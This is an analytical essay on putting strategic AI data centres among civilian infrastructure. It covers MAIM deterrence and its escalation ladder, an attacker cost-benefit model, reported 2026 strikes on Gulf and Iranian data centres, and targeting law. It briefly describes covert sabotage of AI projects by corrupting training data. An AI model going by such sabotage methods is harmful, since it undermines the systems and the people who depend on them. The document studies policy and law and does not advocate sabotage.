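# Placing strategic AI projects among civilian infrastructure as protection against attack

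## What commingling is, and the rules that apply to it

Commingling means placing strategic AI work in the same buildings, neighbourhoods or power networks as civilian life. A strategic AI project is an AI development effort that a rival state regards as important enough to its own security to consider attacking. Such a project needs a great deal of electricity and data centres, which are large buildings full of networked computers. Many suitable buildings belong to companies that also serve banks, shops and hospitals, so a state's most important AI work can end up among civilians without anyone planning it. A state can also put the work there on purpose, hoping that a rival will hold back from a strike that would harm civilians.

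Data centres have already been attacked in wartime. Iranian drones hit Amazon facilities in the Gulf in March 2026, and *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) also reports attacks in Russia and Ukraine. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) discusses the legal justifications for the Russian and Ukrainian attacks. The idea of attacking a rival's project in peacetime, to stop it from producing a more powerful AI, comes from a separate literature on strategy.

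### Why a state might attack a rival's AI project

The best-known version of the idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), which is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains the reasoning. A state that builds such a system will either keep control of it, and may then be able to overpower its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. A rival has grounds to stop the project in both cases. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument depends heavily on the belief that the winner gets a lasting lead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in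 *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, see that belief as the driver of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level across a wide variety of tasks. CNAS, a Washington think tank, doubts in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, but a rival only has to believe that it would to have a motive for sabotage.

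MAIM includes a ladder of escalating actions. The lowest is espionage, such as reading a developer's internal messages. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found all of the new American AI data centres vulnerable to it. The next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs poorly and nobody can be sure why. Then come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, followed by missiles or bombs on the data centre or the plants that supply it, and finally wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call physical strikes "likely unnecessary", but still advise building large AI data centres in remote areas in case one happens. Commingling matters mostly on the upper rungs,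 because a missile, or a cyberattack that shuts down a power station, can directly harm civilians nearby, whereas their presence doesn't hinder spying or the corruption of training data.

Analysts disagree about whether any state would escalate that far. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing but warns that better surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible, leaving a state to consider a missile strike on a data centre and risk nuclear escalation. According to *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, most critics of MAIM think the prospect of massive retaliation makes the threat hard to believe. Even so, in August 2026 CNAS urged American policymakers to run a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might block a Chinese AGI effort. The report, as quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, puts sabotage and cyberattack first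 and treats missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, replied in *Military strikes on China’s data centers?* that talk of armed force against "civilian infrastructure" is no different from terrorism. Neither government's label settles the legal question, because a data centre's status depends on what it does.

### Three forms of commingling

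Cloud companies rent out computing from groups of nearby data centres, called regions. They divide each region into availability zones, so that a fault in one zone should leave the others running. A military customer in an ordinary region shares it with civilian customers. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* recounts that the Israel Defense Forces reportedly used Microsoft's Azure cloud in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and run an OpenAI language model, until Microsoft cut off the intelligence unit involved in October 2025. This exposed both the other customers and the Netherlands, a country outside the war, to the risk of attack. A project to train a frontier model would need far more machines, but it would expose other customers in the same way.

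Sharing of this kind is not technically necessary. The Intercept reports that Microsoft runs two regions reserved for the Pentagon, with data centres in Des Moines and Northern Virginia, while Google says the Pentagon uses both its general public cloud and smaller networks with no connection to the public internet. It is easy to underrate how much depends on a shared region until something breaks. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) lists three large Emirati banks, two payments platforms and the ride-hailing service Careem among the customers that reported outages when the Gulf strikes disabled parts of two Amazon regions.

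A project can also have its own dedicated machines and still be located among civilians. According to The Intercept, Oracle operates facilities in Chicago and Phoenix exclusively for the Pentagon. Destroying those servers would take no civilian service offline, but blast and fire could spread beyond the site. The number of people endangered would depend on the buildings' exact locations, which the companies don't disclose.

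The third form is a shared power grid, where the civilians at risk may live far from the data centre. Anthropic built its Claude model in part on 500,000 chips in an $11 billion Amazon data centre in Indiana. The site gets its electricity from the regional utility, which also supplies homes and businesses. An attacker who finds the data centre too well guarded, or too provocative a target, could attack its power supply instead. The MAIM ladder lists "corresponding power plants" beside data centres on both the open cyberattack rung and the physical attack rung. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that adversaries will also work against the electricity and water projects that data centres need, if only by stirring up local resentment.

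These forms of commingling vary independently, so a planner has to check each one. A campus in empty country can share a grid with a city of a million people, and a military-only cloud region can be in a suburb. For a project like Stargate UAE, the 5-gigawatt AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi, a planner would need at least three separate inquiries to establish who else uses the machines, who lives within reach of a blast, and who loses power if the generators stop working.

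### Shield or side effect

Most of the reasons for putting AI work among civilians have nothing to do with protection. *Data Center Warfare*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, explains that high costs and existing infrastructure leave little room for new data centres in much of Europe, so growth has shifted to the cooler Nordic countries, including Norway with its abundant hydropower. Cheap energy draws investors to the Middle East despite real security worries. Militaries that need quick answers from an AI system want the computing close by, because distance adds latency, the delay while data travels. Israel argues that the large cloud companies offer advanced processors and storage that state-owned data centres alone could not provide. Using existing commercial space is also faster, since it is available now, while Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a project underground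 for protection would take three to five times as long.

A project's location is therefore weak evidence of motive on its own. A planner who never considered attack would often have picked the same commercial region or the same edge of the same city. Useful evidence is something we would expect to find if the planner meant to use civilians as cover, and would not expect otherwise.

Internal records are the most direct evidence of why a site was chosen. A site study ranking locations by price, completion date and grid connection points to ordinary commercial reasons, while a memo counting nearby residents as a defensive asset shows that the site was chosen for protection. Without such records, the options that officials passed over are strong evidence. The usual explanations don't hold if officials turned down a remote site that matched the chosen one on cost, schedule and power, or left a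 dedicated military region half empty while moving sensitive work into a shared one. Timing matters too, since a transfer into buildings full of civilian services just after a rival's threat is much more suspicious than a lease signed years earlier. If the same company's ordinary data centres stand in similar places, however, the strategic project's location probably just reflects the company's usual practice.

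Publicity is a subtler clue that a state is using civilians as protection. Civilians can deter an attacker only if the attacker knows they are there, so a state relying on them has reason to advertise which hospitals and banks share the building. Companies usually conceal both addresses and tenants. A lack of publicity doesn't rule out this intent, since a government can tell potential attackers privately, but a loud campaign about a project's civilian tenants would deserve suspicion. The published accounts of the Dutch, Chicago and Indiana cases contain no evidence of such a campaign.

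Motives will often be mixed. An official may choose a city site for its grid connection and also welcome the protection that nearby civilians could provide. The motive matters greatly for a charge of using human shields, which depends on purpose, but much less for the risk to civilians. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) point out in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine what civilians face once a war starts. This applies as much to a site chosen to save money as to one chosen as cover.

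### The rules on conducting attacks

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a conflict fight. Four of its rules are most relevant to commingling.

- Distinction: an attacker may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: an attacker must not strike a military objective if the expected incidental harm, meaning civilian death, injury or damage, would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
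- Precautions in attack: an attacker must take all feasible steps to avoid incidental harm, or at least to minimise it.
- Passive precautions: a defending state must take all feasible steps to protect civilians and civilian objects under its control from the effects of enemy attacks.

In practice, distinction comes first, because an attacker must show that a data centre is a military objective before weighing incidental harm. The law recognises only civilian objects and military objectives, so "dual-use" is an everyday description and not a legal category. Schmitt (2026) writes in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that civilian infrastructure becomes a military objective only when it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. If a shared data centre meets this test, the attacker must still satisfy proportionality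 and precautions. "Feasible" in both precaution rules means practicable in the circumstances, taking military needs into account, so neither side has to do everything imaginable.

Commingling involves legal duties for both the attacker and the defender. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that a data centre serving both civilian and military users may become a legitimate target, and that states must take feasible precautions to protect their civilians. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues that putting military data and models into a shared commercial cloud makes the civilian infrastructure a more plausible target and the harm harder to contain. A state that moves its AI work in among civilians for protection may therefore give an enemy a legal argument for attacking a building that was previously off limits.

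The main treaty containing these rules is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The United States, Israel and Iran have never become parties to it. The Intercept mentions this as one reason to doubt that the rules will restrain anyone. That may be right, but the three states are still legally bound by the rules, because international law also includes custom. Customary rules grow out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and they bind a state whether or not it has signed a treaty that says the same thing. The International Committee of the Red Cross lists all four rules in its study of customary law. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual also contains them, which makes it awkward for the US government to deny them.

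Some details of the customary rules are open to argument. For example, the United States and Israel take a narrower view than the Red Cross of which civilian parts of a shared building an attacker must count. China, unlike the United States, has joined the Protocol, so in a conflict between them the customary rules would apply to both.

### The rules on resorting to force

A peacetime missile strike on a rival's AI project first raises the question of whether the attacking state may use force at all, which the UN Charter governs. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The recognised exceptions are authorisation by the Security Council and, under Article 51, self-defence if an armed attack occurs.

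The upper rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder are hard to justify under these rules. Training a model is not an armed attack, so a state that bombed a data centre to prevent a future loss of its own power, or of control over AI, would have to claim a right to act before any attack had happened. The governments and lawyers who accept such a right generally require the attack to be imminent, and a training run that might yield a decisive weapon years later is far from meeting that requirement. The Charter also prohibits threats of force, and MAIM deters by threatening. A government that announced it would bomb any project past a certain size would face a legal problem under the Charter even before it attacked. The rules are less restrictive on the lower rungs. States do not normally treat espionage as a use of force. Whether a cyberattack counts as one depends largely on how closely its effects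 resemble those of a physical attack, so wrecking a power plant is much more likely to count than corrupting a data set.

Once a state strikes another, the law of armed conflict applies whether or not the UN Charter permitted the strike. An international armed conflict begins when one state engages in hostilities with another. According to Just Security, Iran started armed conflicts with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain by bombarding them, so the targeting rules governed its attacks on the data centres. The analysis leaves aside whether Iran had any right to use force against those countries, because the rules of conduct apply equally to aggressor and victim.

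Lawyers therefore judge separately whether a state was entitled to use force and whether a particular strike followed the rules on how force is used. An attacker could destroy an isolated data centre, harm no civilians and comply with every targeting rule, yet still have committed an act of aggression. A state lawfully acting in self-defence could break the law by hitting a shared cloud region without considering the hospitals that depend on it. A state that is attacked illegally must also still take passive precautions, so a government that had placed its AI project among civilians would have to explain what feasible steps it took to protect them.

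## Estimating whether civilian surroundings would stop a strike

A rival may attack even without a legal right to, so a planner who counts on civilians for protection has to estimate what the rival would actually do. Writing the rival's choice as an inequality helps show what would have to be true for it to spare a building that holds bank and hospital records. Iran's 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf provide limited evidence to compare with the inequality.

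### The attacker's decision rule

Suppose that a rival is deciding whether to bomb a strategic AI project. In a simple model, it strikes if

p·V > C + w·H

The left side is the attacker's expected gain, where p is the chance that the strike stops the project and V is what stopping it is worth to the attacker. On the right, C is the attacker's other losses, including munitions, diplomatic damage and retaliation. H is the expected civilian harm, and w is the weight the attacker gives to that harm. An attacker ignores civilian harm if w is 0 and counts a unit of it as heavily as a unit of its own losses if w is 1. The weight can come from conscience, respect for the law or worry about reputation, and the model doesn't distinguish between them.

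Take p = 0.6, C = 30 and H = 20. These are invented numbers, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Attacker | Expected gain, p·V | Total cost, C + w·H | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1, V = 100 | 60 | 50 | Strikes |
| w = 2, V = 100 | 60 | 70 | Refrains |
| w = 2, V = 200 | 120 | 70 | Strikes |

The civilians protect the project only in the middle row. The break-even weight is (p·V − C) / H, which is 1.5 when V is 100 and 4.5 when V is 200. A planner who relies on civilian surroundings is betting that the rival's weight exceeds this, but cannot measure that weight directly. The best guide is probably how the rival treated power stations, hospitals and telephone exchanges in earlier wars.

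For an attacker with a weight of 2, the civilians change the decision only if V lies between 50 and about 117. Below 50, the attacker would leave even an isolated site alone, because the expected gain would be less than its other losses of 30. Above 117, it strikes despite the civilians. A strategic AI project is likely to be near the top of this range or beyond it, because the rival in the MAIM argument fears being overpowered for good and will therefore put V very high. Deterring such a rival at V = 200 would require an H above 45, more than twice the original figure. The planner would have to endanger more people as the project became more important.

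V can also rise without any change at the site. A rival might ignore a project for two years and then learn from a spy that it is months from success. The neighbours who were enough to prevent a strike until then may no longer be enough.

Sharing a commercial cloud can also lower p, since the provider may be able to move work from a damaged site to another. But this protection comes from spare capacity, which a project could have without civilian neighbours. Spare capacity also helps less with a large training run, which needs so many linked chips that few other sites could take it over. H is the harm that the attacker expects, which may differ from the harm that would occur. For example, patient records in a shared cloud region add nothing to H if the attacker doesn't know about them.

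### When the attacker wants civilian disruption

Some attackers want to frighten the enemy's public or damage its economy, which makes civilian disruption a reason to strike. Their w is negative, so a larger H makes attacking more attractive to them.

A less important project, with V = 40, gives the attacker an expected gain of 24. In empty country, where H = 0, a strike would cost the attacker 30, so it leaves the project alone. In a city, with H = 20 and w = −0.5, the total cost falls to 20, so the attacker strikes. Moving this project into the city for safety would therefore make it worth attacking.

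A single figure for H also combines casualties with lost services, though an attacker may weigh them differently. It may want to avoid deaths, which bring condemnation, and still welcome a banking outage. For the project with V = 100, suppose that 5 of the 20 units of harm are deaths and injuries, which the attacker weighs at 2, and the other 15 are lost services, which it weighs at −0.5. The total cost is then 30 + 10 − 7.5 = 32.5, far below the expected gain of 60. A planner who applied the weight of 2 to all of the harm would have calculated a total cost of 70 and predicted no strike. This mistake is easiest to make with a shared cloud region, because destroying one may kill very few people but interrupt services for many.

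### Retaliation and sabotage

An attacker that doesn't care about foreign civilians may still fear retaliation for killing them. The model can include this by setting C = C₀ + r·H, where C₀ is the cost of destroying an empty site and r is the cost of the extra retaliation for each unit of civilian harm. The total cost is then C₀ + (r + w)·H. For an indifferent attacker (w = 0), with C₀ = 30, r = 2 and H = 20, the total is 70, so it refrains, as the attacker with w = 2 did.

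This is probably the most plausible way for civilian surroundings to work, since it relies only on the attacker's self-interest. But r covers only the *extra* retaliation. A government that would already respond to the loss of its most important AI project with everything it has could add little for dead civilians, so r would be close to zero. r may also be low if the project is in an allied country and the dead are that country's citizens, or if the attacker can persuade others that the defender is to blame for putting civilians there. An attacker that wants disruption is even harder to deter. If w is −0.5 and V is 100, r would have to exceed 2.

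The model so far compares bombing with doing nothing, but a rival usually has other methods. It will tend to choose the one with the highest value of p·V − C − w·H, if that value is above zero. For the attacker with a weight of 2 and V = 100, bombing scores −10. Suppose hackers could stop the project without destroying the building, and that the chance of success and other costs are the same but H is only 2. Sabotage then scores 26, and civilian harm would deter the attacker only if its weight exceeded 15.

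Pushing a rival from missiles to sabotage benefits the people living nearby, and a planner may think it worthwhile for that reason alone. It does little for the project itself, which would then need strong cyber defences. If those defences make sabotage unlikely enough to succeed, bombing may again be the rival's best option. The assumption that sabotage does little harm to civilians also needs checking in each case, since it holds for corrupted training data but not for a cyberattack on a shared power station.

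### What the drones hit in the Gulf

*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Iranian Shahed drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel launched a joint offensive against Iran. It adds that debris from a nearby strike damaged a third data centre in Bahrain. Amazon's statement, quoted in The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*, also separates the two direct hits from the nearby strike. The statement describes structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting, and mentions no deaths or injuries.

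The drones seriously impaired two of the three availability zones in the UAE region and one in the Bahrain region. Keeping a backup in a second zone didn't help customers whose two zones both went down. Besides Careem, Abuwasel names Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank, the payments platforms Hubpay and Alaan, and the data company Snowflake among the companies that reported outages. Some of the exposed businesses had hardly any presence in the Middle East and hadn't known their work ran through the region. If even these customers didn't know, Iran could only have estimated the civilian harm roughly.

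In April, AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain and its whole region there went offline, probably because of an attack on 1 April. Georgia Tech cites a Financial Times report that a drone struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain that day. Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle's Dubai data center* (2026) describes missiles hitting the headquarters of the telecoms company Batelco at Hamala, which hosts AWS equipment. The two accounts differ on the weapon but probably describe the same attack.

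On 21 July, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of Iran's armed forces that claimed the earlier strikes, said it had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, noted that nobody could independently verify this at the time. Two weeks later, Goldman (2026), in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, treated the July attack as fact and mentioned satellite images of extensive damage to the site. However, his article dates the first attack on the site to 30 April, although Amazon recorded damage there in March.

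On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones. AWS said that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that most customers had moved their work before the Bahrain region failed. The customers who permanently lost data were therefore those who had neither moved nor kept a copy elsewhere. In the model's terms, nearly all of the known civilian harm from these strikes was lost service and lost data.

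### Iran's stated reasons and its lists of targets

Iran has given several reasons for attacking Amazon. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* quotes the state-controlled Fars News Agency, which said after the March strikes that Iran had targeted the Bahrain facility "to identify the role" of such centres in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Iranian state media also argued that the US military was using AI systems hosted on Amazon Web Services, including Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

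The IRGC emphasized revenge more in its later statements. In April it presented its attacks as a response to the killing of Iranians and said it was "disabling the terror machine", as quoted in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). In July it described the Bahrain strike as retaliation for an American attack on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026). An Iranian Telegram post that Goldman cites gave a military reason for the same strike, saying that Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence.

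The military reason for the strikes is plausible in general but unproven for these buildings. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS and hasn't disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the cloud that served Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for the war. This is true of Amazon's cloud as a whole, but the company operates data centres in many countries, and a Pentagon contract doesn't mean that the Pentagon's work is done in Dubai or Bahrain. No public evidence shows that the sites Iran hit hosted any military work, which is a separate question from whether they were lawful targets. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites hosted such work, and the stated aim of identifying the centres' role also suggests that it didn't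 know, if the translation is accurate.

Iran's lists of future targets also grew. On 11 March the Tasnim News Agency, which is affiliated with the IRGC, named sites belonging to Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, IBM, Oracle and Palantir. An opinion article for NDTV highlights Google's Dubai office, Nvidia's research centre in Haifa and Palantir's offices in Abu Dhabi and Tel Aviv. Goldman counts 29 sites and attributes the list to the IRGC. Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets* notes that Tasnim cited no source for its claim that the range of targets was widening. A second announcement on 31 March added Apple, Meta, Intel, HP, Cisco and Dell. As the list grew, it seemed to depend less on what went on inside a given building.

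In April, Iran's armed forces also released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location, near Al Dhafra Air Base, to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Of the places Iran has threatened, Stargate UAE most resembles a strategic AI project.

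### Reported strikes on data centres in Iran

The United States and Israel have reportedly hit data centres in Iran as well. The evidence for these attacks is uneven.

The best documented case is a missile strike on Bank Sepah in Tehran on 11 March. The bank confirmed that a missile hit one of its vital buildings at about one in the morning, and it blamed the United States and Israel. Gooya News' *حمله موشکی به دیتاسنتر بانک سپه، واکنش تند قرارگاه خاتم الانبیا* (2026), a Persian-language report, identifies the building as a data centre belonging to the bank's computing subsidiary. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) calls it a digital security centre, and IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026) calls it a branch. All three place it on Haghani Street or the Haghani motorway, so they are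 almost certainly describing the same strike.

The attackers had an obvious military interest in Bank Sepah, which is largely responsible for paying Iran's armed forces, according to The Jerusalem Post, and was reportedly processing their salaries when the missile hit. It is also one of the country's largest state-owned banks, but neither its civilian business nor the building's location in a capital city prevented the attack. Iranian state media said that at least one employee on duty had died, and the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the branch was "full of employees".

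An apparent cyberattack had disrupted Bank Sepah and another state bank, Bank Melli, the day before the missile strike, which allows a comparison of the two methods. Bank Sepah claimed that it had restored all its services before the missile hit, although Iran International reported that online banking was still unavailable. If the bank was right, its staff had undone the disruption within about a day, so the hackers had not achieved what the missile did. The comparison is weak because the reports don't identify the hackers, and two unconnected attackers may have been responsible. Gooya News relays a claim that technical teams were working an emergency shift to deal with the cyber disruption, so the cyberattack may have put more people in the building when the missile hit.

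Evidence for a second strike comes mainly from the Iranian agency Fars, which reported that a US-Israeli attack on 5 April hit the data centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. Fars said the centre supports Iran's national AI platform and thousands of other digital services. Anews' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026) relays this account and adds that the university's president recorded a video at the damaged site and that there were no reports of casualties. The video supports the claim that the university was damaged, but the description of the data centre's role depends on Fars. If that description is correct, this is the closest known case to a strike on a state's own AI project in shared civilian premises.

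*In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) mentions a third episode, in which American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. It doesn't name the buildings, and it dates the Gulf strikes to 2 March, a day later than RUSI does. Goldman counts only one American attack on an Iranian data centre. The 5 March report should be treated as unconfirmed.

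Iran's reaction to the bank strike is some evidence that civilian harm increases retaliation. A military spokesman called the strike "illegitimate" and said it gave Iran a "free hand" to attack economic centres in the region. Within hours Iran had named banks linked to the United States and Israel as targets (American Banker, *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat*), and Tasnim published its list of technology companies the same day. But the drones had hit Amazon's data centres ten days earlier, so Iran was already attacking commercial sites. The threats also came too late to deter the strike on Bank Sepah. The prospect of retaliation would have had to influence the attackers before they fired.

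### Civilian cost as an attraction

RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati data centres on purpose, because its other strikes had been fairly precise and a data centre is a large target. The commentary suggests three motives, possibly in combination. The first is to disrupt the enemy's military use of the cloud, or to find out about it. The second is economic. Gulf states have worked hard to look like safe places to invest, and American technology companies drive much of the growth in the US stock market, so an attack on those companies' Gulf sites could hurt both the states' reputation and the market. The third is psychological, since people whose payments stop working feel that the war has reached them. Under the economic and psychological motives, harm to civilians makes a strike more attractive, so w is negative.

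Other Iranian attacks support this reading. Goldman describes an Iranian strategy of answering military strength with economic pain, which has also included attacks on refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions. The July strike in Bahrain is hard to explain as an attempt to stop military computing, because the whole region had gone offline in April. It may have been meant to hinder repairs, but retaliation and economic damage seem more likely aims.

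Iran also seems to have treated deaths and disruption differently. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens Nvidia, Microsoft, other tech companies with strikes over alleged attack* reports that when Iran threatened banks in March, its joint military command warned people in the region to stay at least a kilometre away from them. Such a warning reduces the number of people an attack would kill and disrupts ordinary life even if no attack follows. This is roughly what we would expect from an attacker that counts deaths as a reason not to strike and lost services as a reason to strike, although the command may have wanted only to cause alarm.

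Some of the economic damage has occurred. Insurance for data centres has become much more expensive, and some insurers are reluctant to cover them at all. Six people familiar with the planned Abu Dhabi campus told Reuters that the authorities were revising the plans because of the war, though G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned. Amazon's share price, however, rose by about 3% after Iran's March strikes, and analysts expected that customers would now pay for backup in more regions.

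This doesn't prove that Iran wanted to harm civilians, since an attacker indifferent to them could have made the same choice. Suppose Iran put the chance of disrupting military computing, p, at only 0.1, with V at 100 and H at 20 as before. Its expected gain was then 10. If striking meant other losses of 15 for Iran, it would have attacked only with a w below −0.25. If those losses were 5, an attacker with a w of 0 would also have attacked. Iran was already under bombardment and firing at its neighbours, so hitting a few more targets may well have added little to its losses. Evidence for a negative weight therefore has to come from Iran's wider conduct and what it said about its targets.

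The Gulf strikes show that a state at war may attack data centres that major banks depend on, so civilian use doesn't guarantee safety. But the strikes weren't a test of a deliberate shield. The data centres were part of ordinary commercial cloud regions, and no public evidence indicates that Amazon or either host government meant the civilian customers to deter an attack.

Sites that Iran threatened but apparently never hit are harder to interpret. Microsoft denied that Iran had struck any of its facilities, and Iran's claim to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April is unconfirmed. Civilian surroundings could have protected these sites, but so could air defences, a shortage of missiles or a change of priorities, and no public evidence shows what Iranian commanders considered and rejected. Successful deterrence is hard to observe, so the known cases will always include more failures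 of civilian protection than successes.

A planner worried about the kind of attack MAIM describes also has to adjust C. In peacetime, a missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, and that danger might deter the attacker whether the site was in a city or a desert. Once the two states were fighting, the attacker would already be suffering many of the consequences of war, although the risk of nuclear escalation would remain. Its decision would then depend much more on how it weighed harm to civilians.

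## Deciding whether an AI facility is a lawful target

An attacker that intends to obey the law can't strike a civilian data centre, however few people the strike would hurt. A planner therefore needs to know which kinds of AI work make a building a lawful target.

### The two-part test

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I defines a military objective, and states outside the treaty accept the same definition as customary law. An object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An attacker has to establish both conditions and can't infer one from the other.

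An object qualifies by nature if it has an inherent military character, as a warplane does. Schmitt argues that civilian infrastructure never qualifies this way, so a commercial data centre would have to qualify by its location, use or purpose. Location usually matters only if the data centre is inside a military base or somewhere similarly important. Use means what the object does now, and purpose means how the enemy intends to use it later. Most disputes about data centres concern use and purpose.

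The first condition is fairly easy to meet. Under the US Law of War Manual, the contribution need not be direct, although an International Law Association study group wanted a close connection between the object and the fighting. Klonowska and Schmitt, writing for Just Security, say a data centre would not meet the condition if it held only the personnel records of civilian employees, such as park rangers, who do nothing for the armed forces. The amount of civilian work in a building does not affect its status. A power station that supplies a military headquarters contributes to military action even if homes use nearly all of its electricity.

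The second condition excludes more than the first. The benefit must be military and "definite", meaning concrete and perceptible, though it may take time to arrive. In Schmitt's view, frightening the public, hurting the economy or pushing a government to negotiate doesn't count. He acknowledges that the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission blurred this point by treating effective pressure to end a war as a military advantage. If Schmitt is right, two of the three motives RUSI suggested for Iran's Gulf strikes, the economic and the psychological, could not have justified them.

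An attacker has to apply the test to each object separately, so "the enemy's cloud" or "its AI sector" can't be a military objective. If only one of five separate data halls on a campus is used for military work, the other four remain civilian. The attacker must also assess the power station that feeds the campus separately, and it may become a lawful target because one of the halls is. Nuclear power stations have extra treaty protection that ends only in very narrow circumstances. States outside the treaty owe them only "particular care" under customary law.

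The definition of a military objective covers cyber operations as well as bombs, according to *Military objectives*, a reference page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. Lawyers disagree about whether merely manipulating data counts as an "attack", so the definition may not restrict a hacker who corrupts training data, though it does restrict one who destroys a cooling system.

### Applying the test to AI work

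The table gives the likely answer for five kinds of AI work, assuming that a war is already under way.

| What the data centre does | Effective contribution | Definite military advantage | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores military intelligence | Yes | Usually, but backups weaken the case | Military objective |
| Runs military AI models | Yes | Yes, unless other sites can take over at once | Military objective |
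| Trains a model for the armed forces | Yes | Usually | Military objective |
| Has finished training a model now deployed elsewhere | No longer | No | Civilian, unless more military work is coming |
| Trains a civilian frontier model that may prove useful in war | Disputed | Hard to show | Civilian without strong evidence of intended military use |

Stored intelligence helps commanders plan operations, so it easily meets the first condition, but backups complicate the second. Suppose the armed forces keep the same satellite images in three data centres and the attacker can reach only one. Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying this copy still offers a definite advantage, though a small one, which makes the strike harder to justify when the attacker weighs civilian harm. Alcala and Nasu, who teach law at West Point, suggest in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) that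 the advantage might not be enough to make the server a target at all. Their view seems closer to the rule's wording if losing one copy doesn't affect what the enemy can do. An attacker with a realistic plan to destroy all three copies would have a better case.

A data centre that runs military AI models is the clearest target. In the American operations against Iran, AI-assisted systems reportedly helped identify, locate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to ICT4Peace. Knocking out the computers behind such a system would immediately slow the enemy's attacks. Because latency matters so much for such systems, Klonowska and Schmitt thought any military work at the Gulf sites was more likely to be running AI than storing data.

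Training a model for the armed forces resembles making weapons in a factory, because the data centre's product goes to people who fight. Klonowska and Schmitt count training and updating military models among the uses that make a data centre a target. The case for treating it as a target is strongest if the armed forces retrain a targeting model every week on new battlefield images, because a strike would soon leave them with an outdated model. The case is weaker for an early training run that may fail or that engineers could restart on other machines.

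Once the model has been trained and is in service elsewhere, an attacker can't justify bombing the data centre by its past use. Schmitt explains that a military objective becomes civilian again when its military use ends and nobody has reasonable grounds to expect that use to resume. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that its owner can copy to other computers, and bombing the place where it was made would leave those copies working. The training site would remain a lawful target if it also ran the model, held the only copy or was due to train the next version for the armed forces. Otherwise, a rival hoping to stop a military model may lose its legal justification for bombing the training site at about the time the model becomes dangerous, and may have one only for attacking the buildings that run it.

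### A civilian project with expected military value

The hardest case is a company training a frontier model for ordinary customers when officials on both sides expect the model to matter in war. The armed forces aren't using the model or the data centre yet, so the attacker has to rely on purpose, the criterion that allows a strike before the enemy puts an object to military use.

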